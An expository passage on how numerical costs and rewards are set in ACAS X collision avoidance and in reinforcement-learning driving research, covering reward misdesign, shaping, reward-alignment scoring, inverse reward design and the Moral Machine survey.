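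### What the published costs imply

The worst event in the cost function is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simplified model has no sideways motion, so it uses only the 100-foot vertical limit. The near mid-air collision stands in for deaths, which the function does not include, because real collisions are too rare to count. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the collision rate for jet airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours.

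A near mid-air collision is a crude proxy for loss of life. It may hurt nobody, and it has the same cost whether the aircraft carry four people or four hundred. The cost also drops from its full value to zero when the distance between the aircraft increases from 99 to 101 feet.

*Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, a presentation for the FAA (Castle, 2014), lists five values. They are rewards, so unwanted events have negative numbers.

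| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | −1 |
| Alert | −0.01 |
| Reversal, from climb to descend or the other way | −0.01 |
| Strengthening | −0.009 |
| Clear of conflict, for each second without an alert | +0.0001 |

These values are probably illustrations rather than the settings of a working system. Castle gave the talk at a safety forum in Brussels in June 2014, but Kochenderfer had used the same five numbers, with the signs reversed, in the simplified model of 2011. He wrote that he had chosen them "somewhat arbitrarily", though he gave an alert a low cost relative to a near mid-air collision, and gave strengthening a lower cost than reversing because it requires a less severe manoeuvre. By the time of Castle's talk, engineers had already changed several of the costs. The published standard for the airliner version can't confirm the values because it omits the reward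 function, as Stroeve points out in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. Manufacturers receive the finished tables instead.

With illustrative costs of 0.01 for an alert and 1 for a near mid-air collision, the threshold c/L is 1%. Taken alone, an alert is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. If the probability is 3% without an alert and 1% with one, the system should alert. If the probability is only 0.8% without an alert, the system should not alert, even if doing so would remove the risk entirely. An alert followed by a reversal costs 0.02 in total, so the pair has to reduce the probability by more than two points.

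The system earns 0.01 for every 100 seconds without an alert, which offsets one alert. But the simplified model looks only 40 seconds ahead, so this reward can't offset an alert within one encounter. Kochenderfer included it to make the system end an alert once the danger has passed. The reward also raises the threshold for alerting slightly. An alert that lasts 20 seconds gives up 0.002 in rewards, so it must reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.

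The one-point rule describes a choice between alerting now and never alerting, whereas the table compares alerting now with waiting a second and choosing again. The system may therefore wait at a 5% risk if the danger will probably pass on its own and there is still time to act if it doesn't.

### Fifteen months of tuning

Holland and colleagues tuned the airliner variant through nine versions in fifteen months for a flight test in August 2013. For each version they set the costs, computed the table, ran it through simulated encounters and compared the results with those of TCAS. They required the system to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure and gave safety priority.

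The system's developers measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They estimated it from millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. To measure the nuisance to pilots, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters and counted the alerts. They paid particular attention to disruptive alerts, which tell a pilot to climb or descend when levelling off or holding the current course might be enough. They also counted crossings (where one aircraft passes through the other's altitude) and reversals.

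All nine versions had a lower risk ratio than TCAS, but the early ones would have been hard to fly with. The first produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive ones.

The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. This replaced many climbs and descents with milder advice. They also raised the cost of a reversal and effectively banned any further reversal in the same encounter by making its cost infinite. Unlike an infinite cost on a death, this one leaves the system able to choose, because it can always keep the direction it has already chosen.

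The final version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, 59% lower than the 3.60% for TCAS. It also produced 59% fewer alerts, 28% fewer disruptive alerts and 53% fewer crossings. Strengthenings rose by 6% because the system starts with gentle advice and sometimes has to strengthen it. More than half of the remaining risk came from near mid-air collisions that the system caused by sending an aircraft into danger. This risk corresponds to q, the risk that braking adds in the crossing example.

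The fall in alerts is less certain than the fall in risk. Holland and colleagues give it as 59% in their summary but 50% in the body of the paper. The recorded encounters were also ones in which TCAS had alerted, so replaying them shows which alerts ACAS X avoids but not which it would add. In Castle's figures from the following year, ACAS X gave 30% fewer alerts than TCAS for the ninth run, 15% fewer for the eleventh, and 33% to 39% fewer for the twelfth, depending on the surveillance data. The mix of encounters may partly explain why these reductions are smaller.

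Adjusting costs couldn't solve every problem. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that, after six runs, ACAS X was still issuing over a third more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. The model of aircraft motion did not represent these approaches, in which two aircraft fly close together on purpose. The engineers made a separate table for these approaches.

### Costs added in flight

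The costs in the table are offline costs, since engineers fix them before takeoff. The table's five variables leave out some relevant facts, such as height above the ground. Adding ten bands of height to the simplified model would raise the number of states from 8.7 million to 87 million. ACAS X instead uses online costs, which the aircraft's computer applies to the table's figures during the flight. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013) say in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* that they and their colleagues added both kinds of cost as problems emerged during testing and tuning. Some online costs help coordinate the advice given to two aircraft, so that they don't both climb.

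Online costs take less computation, but the table doesn't account for them. It may show a delay as safe because the pilot could descend later, even though an online cost will rule out descending.

Online costs also suppress advisories near the ground, where a descent could be fatal. In January 2025, an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports testimony from Neal Suchy, who runs the FAA's TCAS programme, that neither TCAS nor the airliner version of ACAS X would have told the pilots how to manoeuvre at that height. Both would have given only a traffic alert, which warns pilots that another aircraft is near. Lowering the cost of advisories in the offline table would not have changed this, and Suchy said the height limit itself would have to come down.

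### Do the costs express values?

The illustrative costs are implausible if taken literally as values. Suppose one near mid-air collision in ten is a real collision that kills 150 people. At $13 million per death, a near mid-air collision costs $195 million on average, and an alert, at a hundredth of that, costs nearly $2 million. An airline seems unlikely to pay that much to spare its pilots one interruption. The ban on second reversals is even stranger, because it treats a second reversal as worse than any collision.

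The costs make more sense if they also stand for harms that the model leaves out. Kochenderfer notes that excessive alerts can push an aircraft into the path of a third one and make pilots less likely to comply. A model with two aircraft and a pilot who always complies includes neither danger, so a high alert cost has to cover both. The ban on a second reversal may work similarly. One looks useful in a simulation where the pilot follows every instruction, but a real pilot who has heard "climb", "descend" and "climb" within a few seconds may not follow the last one.

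The later tuning process, as Castle describes it, makes it even harder to interpret the costs as values. A computer searched through combinations of settings, testing each in about 20 minutes of simulation. The settings included the costs of a reversal and a strengthening, and the amount of random acceleration in the model of aircraft motion. That last setting is supposed to describe how aircraft behave, but the search adjusted it too, because it also affects when the system alerts. An outsider watching the finished system would have trouble telling a high cost of collision from a pessimistic forecast, as with the car that brakes early.

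The engineers expressed their values mainly by judging results. About once a week, analysts reviewed the best candidates and said which they preferred. The search then continued with an updated objective. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, quotes Castle on the costs: "We can play with these relative weights". Judging results is a sensible way to work because people can compare two systems by their alert rates and collision risks more easily than they can say what fraction of a near mid-air collision an alert is worth. Designers of driving rewards often do something similar.

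The weakness of this approach is that nobody has to state the trade-off they have accepted. The requirement to match TCAS set a minimum level of safety, but it didn't specify how to divide any further improvement between lower risk and fewer alerts. The engineers could have lowered the risk further by accepting more alerts. Their choice implies how many extra alerts they would accept to prevent one near mid-air collision, but readers can't learn that number from the published standard.

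### Pilots and the limits of tuning

Holland and colleagues' safety figures assume a standard pilot response. Stroeve, at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, ran simulations in which sensor errors and pilots' responses varied. Pilots' performance affected the results much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X. With sensor errors included, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was also often higher than conventional methods suggest.

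Stroeve's result is consistent with the 59% reduction in risk, which compares the two systems with the same assumed pilot. But that reduction may be small compared with how much airlines' risk could rise or fall depending on how pilots respond. In 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the system's instruction to climb. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a table computed for one fixed response can become less safe when pilots depart from it. They built a range of possible responses into the model, which helps with the delays and lapses the engineers have thought of, provided the probabilities are right.

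### Deployment and uncrewed aircraft

International rules now allow airlines to use ACAS X but don't require it. In 2022, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, added ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xo for special operations such as parallel approaches as options in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. FlightGlobal reported in early 2026 that US and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. A bill drafted after the Potomac collision would press the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the US accident investigation board was still urging Congress in late July 2026 to reconcile competing House and Senate measures.

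Other versions extend the method to aircraft that TCAS doesn't suit. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists ACAS Xu for large uncrewed aircraft, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters. The helicopter version is a prototype. In a simulation of the Potomac collision, it gave the helicopter's crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact.

ACAS Xu can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. A single table for both would have been too large to compute, so its designers solved the horizontal and vertical problems separately. Each table minimises its own expected cost, but the combined advice may not be the best available. ACAS Xu also guides remote pilots on how to stay well clear of other traffic before there is a risk of collision. In Stroeve's simulations, two remotely piloted aircraft that followed this guidance strictly could become unable to pass each other.

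## What crash risk do published driving rewards accept?

The engineers of ACAS X could compare each set of penalties with TCAS, but researchers who train self-driving cars have usually had no such benchmark for their rewards. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how often a car could crash under such rewards before it would earn a higher total by staying parked.

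They reviewed 19 publications, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at a top robotics or machine-learning venue. They chose ten for close study and wrote to the researchers responsible, because only one of the ten had fully described its reward, discount, time steps and the conditions that end a run. The ten date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe research from those years, not the robotaxis on the road today.

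### A parked car and a crashed one

The first test compares a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a run in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked run, so a sound reward function should give it the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues could estimate both totals for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, crashing appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total.

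One of the seven rewards, from the team that released the driving simulator CARLA in 2017, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the other lane, and 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecks the car. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Its total is 501, compared with 0 for a parked car. The crash penalty would have to be about 25 million times as large before staying parked scored higher.

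| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning at an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Town driving, CARLA's own reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving from camera images (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
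| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the first two rewards pass. Knox and colleagues point out that the last one is for a game, so road-safety standards don't apply to it.

The size of the crash penalty alone explains little. CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle and still fails, because a car at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second. The intersection reward deducts only 10 points but passes, because a car earns just 1 point, and only once it gets through. A reward can also fail by penalizing a car for standing still. The reward with a motion planner deducts points for every second below the target speed, so its crash penalty would have to be nearly 4,000 instead of 50 for the parked car to score higher.

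All nine rewards give a safe arrival the highest total, so training on any of them should still teach a car to avoid crashes that are easy to avoid. Under CARLA's reward, though, a crash ends the run, and most of the points the car loses are those it would have earned by covering the remaining distance. The loss therefore falls from about 500 points for a crash at the halfway point to about 12 for a crash ten metres from the destination.

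### Kilometres per crash

A reward can pass the first test and still favour very dangerous driving, because the test only covers a crash that is certain. The second test uses an indifference point. It looks for the probability p of arriving safely at which a trip that might end in a crash has the same expected total as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Here G is the total reward for a run, and 1 − p is the threshold probability. The car should stay parked if its chance of crashing is higher than this.

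Suppose a crash has a total of −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10, and the route is 1 km long. Then −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. For each crash, the car covers a third of a kilometre on successful trips and another half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash. In general:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

In this case:

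(0.25/0.75 + 0.5) × 1 km ≈ 0.83 km

A reward with these totals favours driving over staying parked for any car that averages more than 0.83 km between crashes.

The intersection reward comes from research on turns where the car's view is blocked, like the crossing with the parked van. It gives 1 point for completing the turn and subtracts 10 for a crash and 0.01 for each fifth of a second. To calculate the indifference point, Knox and colleagues assumed a clear view, a turn of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, and a 20-second time limit for a car that stays parked. The result is 0.835, or about five successful turns per crash, which is one crash every 0.11 km.

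The reward for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine. It takes off 0.1 points for each tenth of a second, another 0.1 for each step in which the car changes speed, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash at v metres per second. On a 40-metre route, its indifference point is 0.9617, or about 25 successful trips per crash, and the car needs to cover only 1.02 km between crashes. (The study's appendix prints −515.71 as the total for the crash, but the reward's definition gives about −2,342, and the published indifference point follows from that figure.)

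For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's police-reported rate by 37, an estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored higher than not driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

These comparisons are rough. Police reports miss many minor bumps, while most of the rewards penalise any collision. The distances also depend on the route. The intersection reward requires 0.11 km per crash if the trip consists entirely of difficult turns, but almost 3 km if the car meets one every 500 metres. The acceptable chance of a crash also depends on the time limit. When the view was blocked, the researchers gave the car 60 seconds instead of 20, which lowers the total for waiting from −1 to −3.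 If the other totals, including the one for a crash, stay the same, the acceptable chance rises from 17% to 35%.

Human crash rates aren't indifference points either, since a careful driver who crashes once in several hundred thousand kilometres would probably still drive if the risk doubled. The drunk teenager is a better benchmark than the careful driver because the law forbids driving at that level of risk. None of these corrections seems likely to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

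The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the teams used in training. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates that with a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a reward 23 seconds away counts for only a tenth of its value. A crash penalty that looks adequate over a whole trip may therefore have little effect on what the car does half a minute before the crash.

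### Why designers keep the penalty low

A program that learns by trial and error drives badly at first. Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −1,000, and the learner crashes on one trip in ten. Driving then averages −91, so staying parked is the better choice given how badly the learner drives. But a parked car gets no practice, so its driving doesn't improve. If a crash is instead worth −50, driving averages +4 and the learner keeps practising. Nearly all of these cars were learning in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so a low penalty could look harmless.

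Knox and colleagues reply that designers can solve this while keeping a realistic penalty. Designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the example, once the car crashes on only one trip in 10,000, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the average by 0.1, so driving scores higher than not driving. The lower penalties are temporary, and only the final one expresses the acceptable risk.

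This is a convincing account of what the reward should be at the end of training, but it is less clear whether the approach works in practice. Knox and colleagues had not trained a car this way and listed a demonstration as future work.

A large collision penalty isn't always enough, because some learning programs clip rewards to a fixed range. In Knox's example, a collision scores −1,000,000 and reaching the destination scores +1. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would shrink the collision penalty to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

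### Rewards for good habits

Designers often use reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. This helps because when the only reward comes at the end of a trip, it is hard to determine which of the thousands of actions mattered. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. The added rewards encouraged cars to stay in the middle of the lane, overtake, steer straight, or avoid changing lanes.

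All of these habits are sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. The racing game's designers reported that their cars took poor lines through corners partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track. Knox and colleagues advise rewarding the outcomes that matter and letting the learner find out how to achieve them.

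Penalizing fuel use is easier to justify than rewarding a car for staying in the middle of the lane. Fuel costs money, whereas a car that gives up safety to stay centered gains nothing of value in return. A fuel penalty also discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash, but if it is weighted correctly, the far larger penalty for the crash will outweigh it.

One form of shaping avoids the problem. The designer gives each situation a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. On a 1 km route, the potential could be minus the number of metres left, and 0 once a run ends for any reason. Without discounting, a car that arrives gains 1,000 points from the shaping. A car that crashes halfway gains 500 on the road and another 500 when its potential jumps from −500 to 0. A parked car gains 1,000 when its time runs out. The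 extra reward is the same in all three cases, so it can't change which run is best, but it still shows the learner at each step whether the car is getting closer. Driving in circles adds no reward overall, because each lap ends at the potential where it began.

CARLA's point per metre works the same way but has no correction at the end, so a crashed car keeps the 500 points it has earned. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for runs that continue forever, in which shaping by potential is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two ways of behaving only if both start from the same mix of situations.

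Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight publications separated the shaping from the reward for the actual goal, or discussed whether the shaping might change which policy was best. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because crashing earned it more reward.

### Tuning by trial and error

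Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error. Each team wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they liked the result. Without a benchmark like TCAS, a team that judges mainly by eye can accept a reward because its car happens to behave well in the situations the team tested.

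Knox and colleagues worry mainly about overfitting, where a reward works with one learning program, training length and set of roads but fails with others. For instance, a weak learning program may never find that crashing increases its total reward, while a better one does. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for designing a shaping reward, and also when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

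Knox describes a later study that supports this worry. Of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. In an exercise, experts wrote rewards for a simulated creature that had to find food and water on a grid, and 68% of them overfitted. One tried a reward that scored 138,092 on average with a particular learning program, then chose another that scored 1,031 with the same program. 53% had written rewards whose best policy did the task poorly when food and water were 15 steps apart instead of 5. Most had scored each situation by how desirable it seemed, without working out what the scores would add up to over a run. The driving rewards that favour a crash may have come from the same mistake, since a penalty of 10 or 100 looks large beside the reward for a single step.

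A designer can also search for situations that expose a bad reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes new road scenes to test. In one scene, the reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. Such a scene would score as easy on a simple measure of difficulty, so testing only busy or complicated roads could have missed the fault.

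### Putting every attribute in money

Weights are hard to choose partly because they convert between unlike things, such as metres, seconds and collisions. Knox and colleagues propose expressing everything in money, so that a run's utility is the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects. Where an outcome has no market price, designers would use what people are willing to pay, including the value of a statistical life for deaths.

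Suppose, using invented figures, that a 1 km trip is worth $2 more to everyone concerned than leaving the car parked, and that a crash costs $50,000 on average. At the indifference point, p/(1 − p) is 25,000, so the car must drive about 25,000 km between crashes. That is far stricter than any of the nine rewards, and anyone who thinks it too lenient can see which dollar figure to dispute. If the trip is worth $20, the requirement falls to 2,500 km, even though the people outside the car are no safer. Breaking even is also a low standard, and a regulator could reasonably ask for more.

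Assigning values to outcomes is difficult. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same progress on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Rewarding progress by the kilometre, though it seems natural, misses this difference. The value of being dropped off somewhere also depends on the passenger's plans, since someone going to a pharmacy might want urgent medicine or a snack.

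Breaking the law can lead to fines, hours in court and possibly time in prison, which are measured in different units, and it also uses police and court resources. Late braking can frighten passengers even when the car was never in danger, and surveys may not measure this well. Some losses are easy to count twice. For example, separate penalties for collisions and repairs may both include the damage to the car.

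Adding up all the reward terms may be a mistake if success means arriving without a collision, since extra progress then shouldn't make up for a crash. Pricing the terms in money still has an advantage over using unexplained weights, because people have some idea what a wrecked car costs and would notice a wrong price more easily than a wrong coefficient of 0.00002.

### Later checks

Driving rewards still had similar faults in 2024. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorted their objectives into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. It found that researchers often formulated these categories poorly and had no standard for them. It called for a framework to validate rewards.

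One reward from that year fails the first test. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 points per unit of distance, up to 0.5 points per step for speed and 10 for arriving, and subtracts 5 for a crash. If the distance is in metres and a parked car gets 0, a car that crashes any time after the first four metres scores higher than one that stays parked, and a car that crashes halfway along a 100-metre route gets at least 70 points. One case doesn't show how common the fault still is, but the reward's designers described their method as safety-oriented, so aiming for safety evidently doesn't prevent it.

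Muslimani and colleagues offer a way to score a reward before training anything. A person who knows the task ranks several runs, or gambles between runs, and a program ranks the same ones by total reward. If there are no ties, the score, which they call the trajectory alignment coefficient, is

(P − Q)/(P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means the rankings are opposite.

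In the driving example, arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A trip with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected value of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options disagree on that pair and agree on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a score of 0.67 doesn't show that the one disagreement is about whether to drive with a 10% chance of crashing. A perfect score can also mislead. Changing the crash's value from −50 to −91 makes that gamble slightly worse than staying parked and raises the score to 1, but the reward would still rank driving with a 9% chance of crashing above staying parked. The test covers only the gambles people are asked to compare, so a designer who cares about rare crashes has to include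 them, even though human judgment is least reliable there.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between two rewards. In the same food-and-water task that Knox describes, eleven practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked eleven practitioners to do something harder and set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Rewards set by those who saw the score produced landings on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Setting the weights also took a lot of work even with the score, since participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without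 it.

Researchers now also use language models to write rewards, train a policy on each and revise them. This speeds up trial and error, but the rewards can still let a robot score highly while failing the task. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) found this flaw in 10.4% of the rewards from one such system and 4.7% from another, across 20 tasks for robot hands.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of these systems on simulated robots. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so a designer who judged the robot by watching it could easily have approved the reward.

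## Can the numbers be learned from people?

Designers can try to infer a crash penalty from evidence about what people want, rather than setting it by hand. This evidence may be the way people drive, their choices between pairs of outcomes, or a reward function that an engineer has already written. All three contain far more information about everyday events such as hard braking than about deaths.

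### Watching people drive

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program records people doing a task, assumes they do it nearly as well as possible by their own standards, and searches for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. It has to allow for mistakes, since otherwise one odd choice could rule out every sensible reward. A common way to do this, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use in *Inverse Reward Design*, is to make the probability of a course of action proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward.

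At the hidden crossing, braking has a total of −c and proceeding has an expected total of −pL, so a driver of this kind brakes with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>c − pL</sup>)

Suppose a driver brakes half the time when the risk is one in a million, and 88% of the time when it is three in a million. Then c = 1 and L = 1,000,000 fit both figures. A more consistent driver who also brakes half the time at one in a million would have larger values of c and L, in the same ratio.

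Recordings of real driving are much less informative. If driving past a hidden crossing carries a three-in-100-million risk of a death each time, a million recorded passes will contain 0.03 deaths on average. Even a recorded death would reveal little about the driver's values, because the driver almost certainly didn't choose it. A program that assumes people drive nearly as well as possible could even infer from the crash that crashing isn't very bad.

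The program can still learn from the precautions people take, but only if it has information about the risk they thought they were facing, as in the example of the car that brakes early.

Many reward functions also explain the same driving. If every driver in the recording brakes at every hidden crossing, and the lowest risk at any of those crossings is one in 100,000, then with c = 1 any L above 100,000 fits. The recording doesn't show whether a driver treats a death as a million or a billion times as bad as a stop. Those two drivers would behave differently only at crossings with lower risk, and the recording has none.

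### Asking people to choose

Preference learning avoids waiting for rare events by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. The usual model is the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, which gives the probability that someone prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = e<sup>u(A)</sup> / (e<sup>u(A)</sup> + e<sup>u(B)</sup>)

If two outcomes have equal utilities, the probability of choosing either is 50%. If 80% of people would rather have a short delay than a dented bumper, the odds are four to one, and the delay's utility is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. The program finds the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable.

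Suppose that 999 people out of 1,000 prefer the delay to a death, and the other one clicked the wrong button. The logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so with the delay at 0 and the dent at −1.4, the death gets −6.9, which is only about five times as bad as the dent. A car that multiplied these utilities by probabilities would treat a one-in-five chance of killing someone as about equal to a certain dent. If all 1,000 people had chosen the delay, there would be no best fit, because lowering the death's utility would always improve the fit slightly.

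The formula measures how consistently people choose one outcome over another, not how much better they think it is. Asking about gambles fixes this. If half of people choose a short delay over a one-in-a-million chance of a death, the two options have equal utility, and a death is as bad as a million delays. The even split is an estimate of the group's indifference point, a concept from utility theory.

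But people find such questions hard, and their answers can depend on the wording, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. A risk of one in a million per trip is a risk of about 5% over 50,000 trips, and someone who is unconcerned by the first description may be alarmed by the second. If the two wordings produce indifference points that differ by a factor of ten, the car's braking threshold will too.

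### Treating the designer's numbers as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a different source of evidence, the reward function that a designer has already written. In their method, inverse reward design, the agent uses that function to infer what the designer intended, interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, and she wants the robot to stay off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into lava.

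The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour that she would really approve of in the training environment. Let V(r, w) be the total that the behaviour produced by a written reward r would earn in training if w were the intended reward. After seeing r, the agent updates its belief in each candidate w by Bayes' rule:

P(w given r) ∝ P(w) × e<sup>βV(r, w)</sup> / Σ e<sup>βV(r′, w)</sup>

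The sum runs over every reward r′ the designer could have written, and β sets how good the agent assumes she is at writing rewards. The sum matters because some intended rewards give high totals to all behaviour, and that alone shouldn't make them more probable.

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that avoids grass and one that ignores it, and she wrote the first. With β = 1 and three equally likely candidates, the update might look like this.

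| What Alice may have intended | Total if she writes "avoid grass" | Total if she writes "ignore grass" | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is bad, lava is harmless | 3 | 1 | 47% |
| Grass is bad, lava is terrible | 3 | 1 | 47% |
| Grass is good | 1 | 3 | 6% |

The candidate that rewards grass loses most of its probability. The first two stay equally probable because training included no lava, so Alice's reward would have worked equally well whichever she meant. The agent ends up confident about grass and uncertain about lava.

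Uncertainty alone doesn't make the agent careful. If an equally likely candidate made lava wonderful, lava's average value could be zero, and an agent that maximised the average would drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a sample of candidates and choose the route with the best worst-case score across the sample. Since one of the candidates makes lava terrible, the agent goes around it.

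Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point for the candidates. Adding a constant to every utility within one candidate normally doesn't affect the agent's choice, but here it can change which option has the best worst case. If one action is set to zero under every candidate, the agent will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them. In the researchers' tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour seen in training.

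In small grid worlds, an agent using the method reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor reading for each type of terrain. The method still helped when the agent had only raw sensor data and no label for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted everything into grass, dirt or target, because the agent had more trouble finding weights on the raw data that would explain the behaviour her reward produced. The method also makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask the designer instead.

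A driving agent's penalty for killing someone could go untested in training, as the reward for lava did. If nobody steps into the road during training, penalties of 10 and 10 million lead to the same driving, so the agent has no reason to trust the number the engineer chose. Such doubt would have been useful for an agent given a crash penalty of 0.00002.

The designer still has to choose the range of candidate penalties, and for deaths that choice almost alone determines the risk at which a car brakes. If the penalties run up to a billion times the penalty for stopping, a car that assumes the highest one brakes at any risk above one in a billion. If they have no upper limit, it brakes at any risk, however small, just as it would with an infinite penalty.

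The method also relies on the designer having an intended reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes her as knowing it implicitly. Alice surely knows that she doesn't want her robot in lava, but an engineer may have no settled view, even an implicit one, on whether ten seconds is worth a four-in-a-billion chance of a death.

### Forty million answers about crashes

The largest attempt to ask the public about deaths in car crashes is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. It shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. One group dies if the car stays on course, and another dies if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

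Each session has 13 dilemmas. Each group contains one to five characters of 20 types, including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. The dilemmas vary nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or less fit
- high or low social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- legal crossing or jaywalking
- staying on course or swerving

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in one that included Latin America. It conflicts with rules proposed by a German government commission in 2017, which would prohibit any distinction by age.

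Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 such answers from 1,303,778 people to build a program that chooses for the car. For each person, the program fits weights for 23 features of a group, such as the number of girls in it and whether the group is crossing legally. The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of the group's features. The probability that the person prefers one outcome to another rises with the difference in utility, much as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it follows a cumulative normal curve.

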